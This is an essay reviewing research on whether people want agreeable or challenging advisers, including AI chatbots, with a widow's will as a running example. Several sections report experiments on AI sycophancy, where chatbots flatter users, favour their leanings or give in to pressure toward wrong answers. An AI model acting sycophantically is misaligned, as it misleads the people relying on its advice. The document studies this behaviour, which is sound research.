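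Surveys suggest much more separation. This may be partly because people use a question about their favourite channel to declare their politics. A conservative may name Fox News but watch it only occasionally.

The tracking data have limits too. They miss television, radio and print, and they don't record why someone visited a site. They also usually score the slant of a whole website, so a recipe on a liberal newspaper's site can count as liberal news. Still, they record behaviour, and they are good evidence that most people don't avoid everything they disagree with.

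Visits to mainstream news sites are weaker evidence that people want to be challenged. Someone who opens such a site for the election results will see some unwelcome facts, but didn't go there for them. The site is more like a neutral adviser than a challenging one. People seem to tolerate a fair amount of disagreement when it comes with something they want. If so, an AI that raises an objection while drafting a widow's will may reach many people who would never choose a challenging adviser.

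Wittenberg and colleagues tracked the browsing of 3,354 American adults and gave some of them, chosen at random, articles attributed to Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC or the Food Network. The articles changed few opinions among people whose browsing was more partisan, and the changes came mostly when the source was on the reader's own side.

### Comfort, competence and effort

People may prefer a source that agrees with them because agreement is comfortable, because they take it as a sign that the source is competent, or because it saves them work. Each reason would lead them back to the source that agreed with them, so this behavior alone doesn't show which one applies. But the three reasons lead to different predictions about how people would respond to an AI adviser known to be highly accurate.

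If people want comfort, a challenging adviser becomes less appealing the more accurate it is. The widow can dismiss a careless objection more easily than a good one, which might upset her. Consistent with this, Hart and colleagues found a clear preference for agreement when the sources were experts (*d* = 0.41 for expert sources on the participant's own side) but not when they were novices. The stronger preference among unconfident people also fits, if they have more to fear from an objection. However, in the few studies that deliberately varied expertise, the expertise of the agreeing source made more difference than that of the opposing one. People may have been drawn to experts on their own side more than they feared experts on the other.

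Kiil writes in *Looking for relief* that researchers assume the comfort explanation more often than any other, but have very rarely tested it and have generally not found support for it. In *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, Petrova (2026) reports on an experiment in which strategies for managing emotions did not narrow the partisan gap in how people respond to fact-checks. However, the people in that experiment had already encountered the unwelcome information, and comfort could still affect whether people look for it.

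Comforting information can also conflict with what a person believes. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes people who faced a threat to their health and chose reassuring information. Tentative evidence suggests they did so even when it conflicted with their own opinion. If so, someone who wants comfort might welcome an adviser that challenges their views with good news, such as one that tells the widow she owes her children less than she thinks.

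The second explanation starts from *naïve realism*, the belief that one sees the world as it is. People who believe this tend to conclude that those who disagree are ignorant or biased, and so not worth consulting. In a 2022 review, Minson and Dorison compare all three explanations and judge that naïve realism has the strongest evidence, though they consider the question open. In their 2019 talk *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson proposed that dissonance should make people anxious when they meet disagreement, while naïve realism should make them angry, which offers one way to tell the two explanations apart. In the article that followed, they found across four studies with 1,707 people that each side overestimates how threatened the other feels. So we may be too quick to assume that people who avoid a challenge are afraid of it.

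It can be quite reasonable to judge a source by whether it agrees with you, and economists build the same inference into their models of slanted news. Suppose the widow is 80% sure of her view on some question with a right answer. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. A good adviser would disagree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the adviser disagrees, then

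P(good | disagrees) = (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

Suppose an adviser disagrees with a person, and her trust in it falls from 50% to 34%. If it had agreed, her trust would have risen to about 60%. She has done nothing irrational, but if she repeats this with several advisers, she will end up with one that shares her mistakes.

This can't be the whole explanation either. The surer the widow is of her view, the more she should distrust an adviser who objects to it. Confident people should therefore show the strongest preference for agreement, but Hart and colleagues found that they show the weakest. Perhaps confident people distrust the other side's sources as much as anyone but read them anyway because they expect to refute them easily.

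The third explanation is that considering opposing views takes more mental effort. PsyPost's *How unexpected news angles help partisan readers spot misinformation* (2026) describes research by Jackson and Hoewe, who start from the premise that readers think little about a story that fits their views and harder about one that doesn't. Participants in one of Frimer and colleagues' studies gave expected effort as a reason for not wanting to hear the other side. But the researchers combined effort and anger on a single scale, so their result can't separate the effects of the two.

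If people avoid opposing views because of the effort involved, an AI could help a lot, since it can state an objection in two sentences and answer questions about it immediately. Its accuracy would then matter mainly because it saves the user from checking. That makes moral deference tempting, since the easiest response to a reliable adviser is to follow its advice. But thinking is only part of the effort of changing a belief. Albarracín suggests that people stick to their beliefs largely because changing them might prevent them from living the lives they now live. Even if a chatbot took only a minute to explain why the widow should reconsider her will, she would still have to explain her decision to her son.

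Several of these explanations could be true at once. Frimer and colleagues found that people also prefer to hear from those who share their taste in cola or airline seats. Such differences seem unlikely to threaten anyone or to take much effort to understand, so some of the preference may simply be that people enjoy like-minded company.

### Track records

People have less reason to judge an adviser's competence by whether it agrees with them once they have better evidence. Suppose the widow has watched an AI answer many questions about tax and pensions, later checked the answers, and is now 99% sure that it is a good adviser. If it disagrees with her on another of these questions, her trust in it falls only to about 98%, while her confidence in her own view drops from 80% to about 32%. The same disagreement from the untested adviser would have lowered that confidence only to 63%. So if people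 choose sources that agree with them mainly because they think those sources are competent, a very accurate AI could overcome the preference on factual questions just by being right often enough where people can see it.

An AI adviser has no such record on values. The tax office will eventually tell the widow whether the AI was right about her tax bill, but she has no comparable way to find out whether she should have put strangers before her children. She is left to judge the AI's values by how well they match her own, so each disagreement counts against it, as it did when the AI was untested.

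She might extend the trust the AI has earned on facts to moral questions. This is sensible to the extent that her moral view depends on facts or consistent reasoning, which the AI has shown it is good at. If she thinks equal shares are fair because she has badly underestimated her daughter's lost pension, the AI's record on pensions is a good reason to listen. It is a much weaker reason to trust the AI on which of her aims should come first.

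People may also react differently to disagreement about values. According to PsyPost's *People are far more disturbed by someone who is wrong*, participants were more upset and frustrated when they saw another person's belief as incorrect than when they saw it as merely different. Someone who regards values as a matter of personal outlook might therefore find it easy to listen to an AI that questions hers. But she would also have less reason to change her mind, since she wouldn't think the AI had found a mistake.

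## Whether people want to become morally better

An AI adviser that challenges people's values might appeal to those who want to become morally better, just as people pay trainers to push them harder than they would push themselves. Psychologists have asked how common it is to want to become morally better.

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) had 800 people rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew the participants well rated them on the same traits and said how much they wanted each trait to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability or productiveness.

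The gap can't be only because people think they are already honest and kind enough, since it remained after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how people scored on each trait to begin with. People generally wanted more change where they rated themselves worse, but this link was weaker for moral traits. So those with the most to gain from moral criticism may not want it much more than anyone else. Their friends may not push them either, since friends wanted people to change less than those people themselves wanted to.

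*What's in It for Me?* (2025) attributes the low priority people give to moral improvement to a belief that it harms well-being more than other kinds of self-improvement do. People may overestimate that harm, as they overestimate how bad opposing political views will make them feel. Leach and Iyer (2023) add that people want to see themselves as good and consistent, and that these motives can outweigh the wish to improve. If the widow accepted that equal halves would be unfair, she might also have to accept that for six years she hadn't noticed what her daughter was giving up.

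These findings are more about how well people live up to their values than about whether those values are right. People can want to be more honest without wanting to hear that they overrate honesty, and can wonder whether they are wrong about euthanasia while being content with their character. Sun and Goodwin's result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people want their values challenged, though it gives little reason to expect a large unmet demand for such challenges.

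People may also resist moral change because their moral traits matter so much to them. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits in order, from reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental to empathy and kindness as the most. The concern people mentioned most was authenticity.

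But someone who refuses a pill that would alter her kindness might still listen to an argument that she is being unkind, because an argument, unlike a pill, contains reasons she can judge for herself.

### Choosing not to know

People can say in a survey that they want to be kinder without giving anything up. Economists have instead observed what people do when a piece of information might oblige them to give up money. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one player chose between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and an anonymous second player $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When choosers knew both players' payoffs, 74% picked B, giving up a dollar so that the other player would get four more.

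In another version, choosers saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or the other way round:

| Option | Chooser gets | Other player gets, if interests conflict | Other player gets, if interests match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Choosers could click a button, for free, to find out whether interests conflicted. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click. When interests did conflict, only 37% chose the fair option, half the earlier share.

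Of those who clicked and found a conflict, 75% were fair, about the same as in the version where everyone knew. Out of every 100 choosers who faced a conflict, about 50 clicked, and 37 of those were fair. If the two versions drew similar people, roughly 37 of the 50 who didn't click would also have been fair had they known. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

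To test whether people had avoided the button only because clicking was a nuisance, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced it with two folders, one that revealed the other player's payoffs and one that didn't. Opening either took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The study had 54 students, and about half of the choosers still opened the uninformative folder. When the players' interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78% to 22%.

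The pattern has held up in larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it automatically.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, found that the rate of willful ignorance ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies, with a median of 44%. Time pressure raises the rate. It falls when being fair costs less, and it fell sharply in an experiment where people saw the information unless they opted out. Some studies, including ones in Norway, found no effect. Grossman and Hua also note that people often seek information when it doesn't add to their obligations, so they are not averse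 to moral facts in general.

### Evasive or just inattentive

Nearly everyone who declines to look then takes the extra dollar, but this doesn't show that they are all evading a duty. A chooser who doesn't know the other player's payoffs has no good reason to turn the dollar down, so someone who skipped the button out of boredom would take it too.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these motives by removing the chooser's own stake. In their new version of the experiment, the chooser decides what two other people get, so staying ignorant can't excuse a selfish choice. Across four studies with 4,626 people, between 66% and 81% of the avoidance remained, so at most about a third of it came from a wish to be selfish without looking or feeling selfish. For the rest, Exley and Kessler point to laziness, inattention, confusion, and a dislike of bad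 news or of choosing between people.

They tested different people in each version, so they couldn't tell which individuals were evasive. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same people several kinds of choice over ten days. In one, people divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In the last, one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, so there was nothing to weigh up. The share who declined to look was 23%, 20% and 13% respectively.

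People who looked away only when their own money was at stake made 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant in the first kind of choice. People who looked away only when there was something to weigh up, whether or not their own money was at stake, made 19%, and people who never looked, and so were probably not paying attention, made 33%. Many people in the first of these groups were selfish whether or not they knew the consequences, so they had little to hide. About 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who looked away only when their own money was at stake and also switched from generous to selfish when they could avoid knowing. These people tended to be moderately generous.

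If 40% of people decline to look and between a fifth and a third of them are evading, then about 8% to 13% of all people are evading. The figure might be higher in real life, where fairness can cost much more than a dollar. An AI adviser could more easily help the large inattentive group than the evasive one, since it can mention an overlooked fact in a sentence. But people's failure to click a button doesn't suggest strong demand for moral improvement.

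### Changing the standard

The button reveals a fact about consequences, and most people making the choice already think it unfair to take $6 and leave someone $1. Those who avoid that fact are therefore avoiding a challenge to their means rather than their values. Spiekermann argues that people also avoid learning which moral standard applies, or adopt whichever one suits them, and this is closer to avoiding a challenge to their values.

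He describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which people in pairs each stuffed ten envelopes. One member of each pair earned 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45 cents, for reasons unrelated to their work. The better-paid member then divided the pair's joint earnings and kept 59% on average, which could be plain selfishness. But when Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers in identical positions, they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate, though they had nothing to gain. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally.

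After taking the larger share, some people seem to have come to believe that the higher rate justified it. Spiekermann puts them at 39%, excluding people whose choices didn't fit the theory. He allows that they may instead have favoured the stranger who resembled them. If they did change their standard, a challenging adviser would have a harder job with them than with people who avoid the button. They wouldn't feel they were hiding from anything, and reminding them of the facts wouldn't help because they already knew them.

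Some people who avoid the button may not be hypocrites. Spiekermann and a colleague suggest that some people sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure it will help. An adviser could question that principle by asking, for instance, whether a driver may speed past a school because he isn't sure any children are outside.

### Moral advice from a machine

Even people who want moral advice may not want it from an AI. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war, conducted before chatbots were common. In the first, 242 Americans and Canadians rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much authority a human driver and a computer program should each have to make life-and-death decisions on the road. They rated the human at 4.33 and the program at 2.80.

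People objected to machines making decisions, even when the decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They were less averse to a machine that only advised while a human decided. So their answers are better evidence of how people feel about letting AIs decide than of how they feel about consulting AIs.

More recent studies have asked people to judge AI advice itself. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The raters preferred GPT-4's, but the human evaluations were written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the raters were responding to writing style.

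*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a stronger comparison for GPT-4o, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these questions. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no clear difference in nuance.

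*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used letters to the same column to test whether people would accept such advice. The study split 642 people into three groups. Those who saw only the letters chose a human expert over an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Those who read both answers and were told who wrote each chose the human's answer 53.2% of the time. Those who read both answers without being told who wrote them chose the human's 46.3% of the time.

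Much of the initial resistance thus seems to be a guess about quality that people abandon once they have read the advice. Resistance may have fallen less than it appears, because the first group said whom they would want to hear from, while the others said which answer was more useful. The study also used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and current systems are far more capable.

All these raters were judging advice to somebody else, so they had no money or pride at stake and could enjoy seeing a stranger told to apologise. Their ratings are good evidence that people can find an AI's moral reasoning impressive, but not that they would welcome it about their own behaviour.

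The content of the challenge matters too. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisers to be more *utilitarian* than humans, meaning readier to do whatever produces the most good overall, even if it harms someone, and that people distrust advisers that reason this way. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that trust depends on whether people are comfortable with an AI's kind of moral reasoning, as well as on its accuracy. This is a problem for an adviser that challenges people's values, because one of the most obvious challenges to ordinary values is utilitarian. An AI that asked the widow whether strangers need her money more than her children do would confirm many people's suspicion that machines are utilitarian.

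### Refusing to defer and still wanting reasons

Some people who turn down an AI's moral advice may be acting on principle. Philosophers have long found something odd about moral deference, or adopting a moral view on someone else's word. Most of us believe a mechanic who says the brakes are worn, but if we give up meat only because a friend who is usually right about such things says eating it is wrong, we seem not to have thought the question through ourselves.

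Sarah McGrath (2009) calls this a puzzle, especially for moral realists. If there are moral facts and some people know more of them than others, believing an expert ought to be as sensible in ethics as in car repair. She confines the puzzle to *pure* moral deference, in which a person already knows the relevant non-moral facts and takes only the moral verdict from someone else. The widow who accepts an AI's figure for her daughter's lost pension isn't deferring in this sense. In later work, McGrath suggests that part of the answer is that we have no independent way to check who is reliable about morality. An AI's lack of a track record on values is an example of this problem.

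Alison Hills (2009) gives a different answer. She accepts that deference might give someone moral knowledge, but argues that it does not give *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. People who have moral understanding can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills thinks we need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, and to justify ourselves to the people we affect, as the widow may have to do with her son.

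David Enoch (2014) argues that when we risk wronging other people, we should minimise that risk, which sometimes means deferring to someone whose moral judgement is better than ours. Refusing to defer so that we can work the question out ourselves would put our own moral achievement ahead of the people our mistake would harm. Enoch agrees that someone who has to defer lacks something worth having, but he denies that this makes deferring wrong.

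Enoch's argument is strongest when the decision is urgent, the harm would fall on others and the adviser is known to be better. The last condition is hard to meet with an AI, for the reason McGrath gives. Hills's argument is strongest when there is time to think and the person will face similar decisions again.

However, an adviser can challenge people's values without asking them to defer to it. If the AI tells the widow only that she ought to leave her daughter two-thirds, her choice is whether to obey. But if it adds that her daughter gave up six years of full pay, and that the widow would expect some compensation if she had done the same for a sister, she can check the first claim against payslips and the second against her own sense of fairness. If she then changes her will, she does so for those reasons, which would be just as good if she had found them in a novel.

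Hills distinguishes trusting someone's moral word from treating it as advice, which a person examines and accepts or rejects on its merits. On her view, people have reason to seek out objections, since answering them is a good way to find out whether they understand their own position. On Enoch's view, they also have reason to listen, because they can hardly defer to better judgement without hearing it. Philosophers who disagree about deference can therefore agree that people should hear challenges backed by reasons.

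In practice, it is harder to tell following reasons from deferring. An AI that can argue well for any conclusion may leave users feeling that they understand a view when they have only been outtalked. Some good reasons may also be too complicated for users to check, in which case they must defer to the AI or do without those reasons.

People can also use the principle of making up their own minds as an excuse. It is a fair reason to refuse to obey an adviser, but not to leave the adviser's arguments unread. Researchers could distinguish principle from evasion by offering people the reasons without the verdict and seeing whether they read them. The surveys on moral advice from machines did not do this, so people who told Meincke and colleagues that they would rather hear from a human may have been protecting their own judgement, doubting the AI's, or hoping for a gentler answer.

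## Experiments in which people choose between agreeable and challenging AI

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether people want an AI adviser that challenges them. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice about. Each person discussed it with a confirming, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o, for three turns each. The researchers labelled the versions only Models A, B and C, and then asked people which one they would most like to keep talking to.

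Of the 500 people, 54.6% picked the confirming adviser. The test statistic in the article implies that one of the other two advisers, challenging or neutral, got 25.0% and the other got 20.4%, but not which. Excluding people who picked the neutral adviser, either 69% or 73% preferred agreement to challenge. That is close to the 66% to 72% implied by Hart and colleagues' review of older studies, most of which used printed material, so people seem to want agreement from a chatbot about as much as from an article.

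Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people for their reasons. Most people seem to have chosen an adviser for being pleasant to talk to rather than for giving good criticism. Those who picked the confirming adviser were the most likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging adviser to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging adviser were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

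The question encouraged that. The widow might enjoy an evening with the chatbot that admires her even-handedness and still want a tougher one to review her will before she signs it. The answer also had no consequences. Three turns gave an adviser enough time to raise an objection but hardly enough to help much. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also reasons far less well than current systems, and a better challenging adviser might have appealed to more people.

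Two other studies in the same article suggest that people don't go to an AI expecting companionship. In one, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted care and validation much more from a person, but wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. In the other, 391 people talked to either the confirming or the neutral adviser. They rated the confirming one higher for care and validation, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. So people say they want advice and new perspectives from an AI, but after trying several, most prefer the one that gives them the care and validation they said they wanted from people close to them. But each study had different participants, so few individuals may have been inconsistent.

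### Three weeks with an assigned adviser

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a confirming, neutral or challenging adviser, or to no AI. They asked those with an adviser to have twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

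Three weeks of agreement had no detectable effect on *intellectual humility*, a person's readiness to accept that their own beliefs may be wrong. People with the confirming adviser ended up about as humble as people with the neutral one (*d* = 0.01), and they didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person. The researchers treat the lack of effect on humility as a missing benefit, because feeling understood by another person tends to make people humbler. But if flattery quickly made people surer of themselves, users of confirming advisers would become harder to interest in a challenge, so the result is also mildly reassuring.

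Some of the other results are more worrying, though the effects were all small. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but those with the confirming adviser had a weaker preference than those with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the confirming adviser left people feeling more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. Friends often raise awkward points, so a confirming adviser could reduce how often a person is challenged by anyone.

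About 16% of the people with an AI adviser didn't finish all twelve conversations, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three advisers. If people found repeated challenge unbearable, more of those with the challenging adviser should have quit. The $10 bonus for finishing may have kept them going. Still, people seem willing to put up with a challenging adviser they wouldn't have picked, at least for three weeks and with a small bonus for finishing.

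### Choices with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less demand for flattery. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a list of 30 that economists often study. In one, people have $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they send doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. In others, people invest money, estimate a tax bill, or say whether they would support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Most of the decisions affected how much people earned.

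Each person read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. Some then made their final choice immediately, while others first talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. One chatbot was instructed to imitate an ordinary assistant like ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%.

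After each conversation, people said whether they would like to use the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation. The researchers acted on one of these answers for a randomly chosen 1% of people, which gave people some reason to answer honestly. On average, 65% wanted the same chatbot again. The extra flattery reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also made the chatbot seem 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. The underlying model had a larger effect, with people over five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

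Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or save the conversation for a later decision. People wanted the AI most for complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often for moral ones, such as how much to give a stranger. Because the number of conversations was fixed, the result shows where people think an AI is most useful. It suggests weaker demand for moral advice, but not that people reject such advice altogether. When AI advice is nearly free, people don't have to save it for the decisions where they think it helps most.

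### What ordinary advice did to the choices

To measure the effect of the advice, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who began by leaning in opposite directions:

polarisation = average choice of those leaning towards more − average choice of those leaning towards less

Among people who had no conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. People who leaned towards more chose less than they otherwise would have, and people who leaned towards less chose more. With the extra-flattering chatbot, the gap was about as wide as with no conversation.

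Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did.

Part of the effect may be an artefact, because three of the 30 decisions were yes-or-no choices. Someone who leans towards yes can only move towards no, so even random changes of mind would narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced those three choices with people's stated certainty, the effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly above zero.

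Their explanation is that a mildly sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side but still mentions things the user had overlooked. People are most likely to have overlooked points against the side they favor, so those points influence them more. Consistent with this, when a decision had a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The effect was no weaker for moral decisions. But it's hard to say whether moral choices got better, because the chatbot made generous people a little less generous and stingy people a little less stingy.

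This suggests that even an ordinary adviser can challenge people to some extent. An AI assistant might tell the widow that equal halves is a sensible plan and then mention her daughter's lost pay, so she would hear the objection from an adviser she likes. Most such objections challenge the means people choose, though. For example, in one task people decide how much paid counting work to take on. The considerations that Conlon and Schwardmann list for it include the good hourly wage and the boredom, and people already care about both.

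### Why people wanted flattery in one experiment and not in the other

The two experiments asked people to choose for different purposes, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues asked whom people wanted to talk to about their own lives, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked which chatbot people wanted for another economic decision, where a good answer could earn them money and nobody's pride was at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy might have stronger effects on questions that touch people's identity or ego, as questions about a person's values often do. The sums were also small, so their result doesn't show that people prefer candour when a lot depends on it.

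The experiments also compared different amounts of flattery. In the three-way choice, the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral adviser, which made it less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. In the economic experiment, the least agreeable option was an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, and every one raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. People may want about as much agreement as these models already give and gain nothing from more. In that case, they would choose a confirming adviser over a neutral one, but not an extra-flattering one over an ordinary one.

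The economic experiment also didn't include a challenging adviser. Someone who asked for "a different chatbot" may have wanted one that argued more, one that flattered more, or just a change. So the experiment is good evidence that people don't want unlimited flattery, but it provides little evidence about whether they want to be challenged.

### Accuracy and approval

A third experiment, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of AI behavior. In it, 200 Americans discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, point out bad reasoning and stay respectful. The second was the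 ordinary model, the third was mildly sycophantic, and the fourth was strongly sycophantic.

People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. This is what one would expect if people's liking for agreement levels off at about the amount of agreement ordinary models already give.

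The "gap" in the title comes from comparing these ratings with a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. People gave their lowest ratings to the most reliable version, but this doesn't show that they knowingly prefer an adviser that gets things wrong, because they hadn't seen it resist that pressure, and a question like whether to ban plastics has no answer they could check. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale that the study cites, people named truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI.

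The accuracy-first version wasn't unpopular either, scoring 3.66 out of 5 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The ordinary version scored higher, with 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. Most people probably wouldn't mind using an adviser with the lower scores if it were the only one available, but it will struggle to keep them when they can easily switch to a more agreeable one.

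People may have liked the adviser less because it disagreed with them, or only because of how it disagreed. The experiment can't separate the two, because the instructions changed both the adviser's manner and its readiness to agree. A more tactful adviser could win people back if the manner was the problem, but tact would help less if people disliked the disagreement itself. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues also found that people prefer AIs that agree with them.

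People ended up less confident of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the ordinary one, but they changed their opinion about equally often with all four versions. In a companion study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were equally good whichever version they used. The widow would have little reason to go back to a critic if her letters came out no better than with a flatterer. But the emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and a critic may be more useful on a harder task.

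### Picking an AI on one's own side

People can choose an AI for its apparent political leaning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two chatbots that would help them check news headlines. The researchers listed some of the outlets each chatbot would draw on, but didn't say that either had a political leaning. One list included The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other included Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

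Among moderates, 75.4% also chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they thought its sources were better. Liberals were only 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to pick their own side's chatbot, while conservatives were 40 points more likely. If the moderates show how people choose without much political loyalty, this suggests that conservatives were more partisan than liberals in their choice. However, liberals had less room to exceed the moderates, and with only 293 people in the experiment, these differences are imprecise. More than a third of conservatives still chose the chatbot that relied on left-leaning outlets.

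In another experiment, He and colleagues gave 412 people both chatbots in turn, including the one they might have avoided. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. When it correctly rejected a false one, their trust fell by 0.78 points. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that people were less ready to believe a true headline unwelcome to their side when the other side's chatbot confirmed it. Most people can evidently learn from an adviser they wouldn't choose. But they also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, and their trust in true headlines fell by about a point when a chatbot called them false.

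Americans' choices among real AI products also differ by political party. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and then choose one to help with questions that paid them for correct answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later task that paid for accuracy.

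Paying people to be right didn't seem to make their choice of AI less partisan, though it should have if they picked a like-minded AI for comfort. This fits better with the idea that people treat agreement as a sign of competence. A Republican who wants the right answer may sincerely expect Grok to have it. The comparison is imperfect, because people had already seen the systems' answers before the paid task, and some were choosing between familiar brands.

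Overall, 71% of people went back to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' figures for each group imply that about 77% did so when they could see the models' names, and about 65% when the models had neutral labels. Brand loyalty explains some of this, but most people returned even when they couldn't see the names. They may have been right to return if the model had served them well, but someone whose first adviser confirms their values may not try many others.

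*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. People's questions showed little sign that they were looking for agreement. But when the researchers showed 970 people supportive, opposing or balanced replies, people found the opposing replies the least credible, and those replies made them seek out more information on their own side. In the last study, 495 people chose which of ChatGPT's arguments to read, and they chose more that agreed with them than disagreed. So people may ask a chatbot a fairly open question and start looking for support only after it disagrees with them.

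### Liking one adviser and learning from another

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss one of five topics, such as taxing the rich or testing on animals, with an AI for three to five minutes. The AI took a side at random. People whose AI shared their opinion found it more competent, warmer, more trustworthy and more satisfying to talk to.

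People consistently trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, but the difference was modest. The correlation between people's support for a proposal and their trust in the AI was 0.29 when the AI argued for the proposal and −0.24 when it argued against it. Agreement therefore accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in trust, and many people trusted an AI that opposed their view or distrusted one that shared it.

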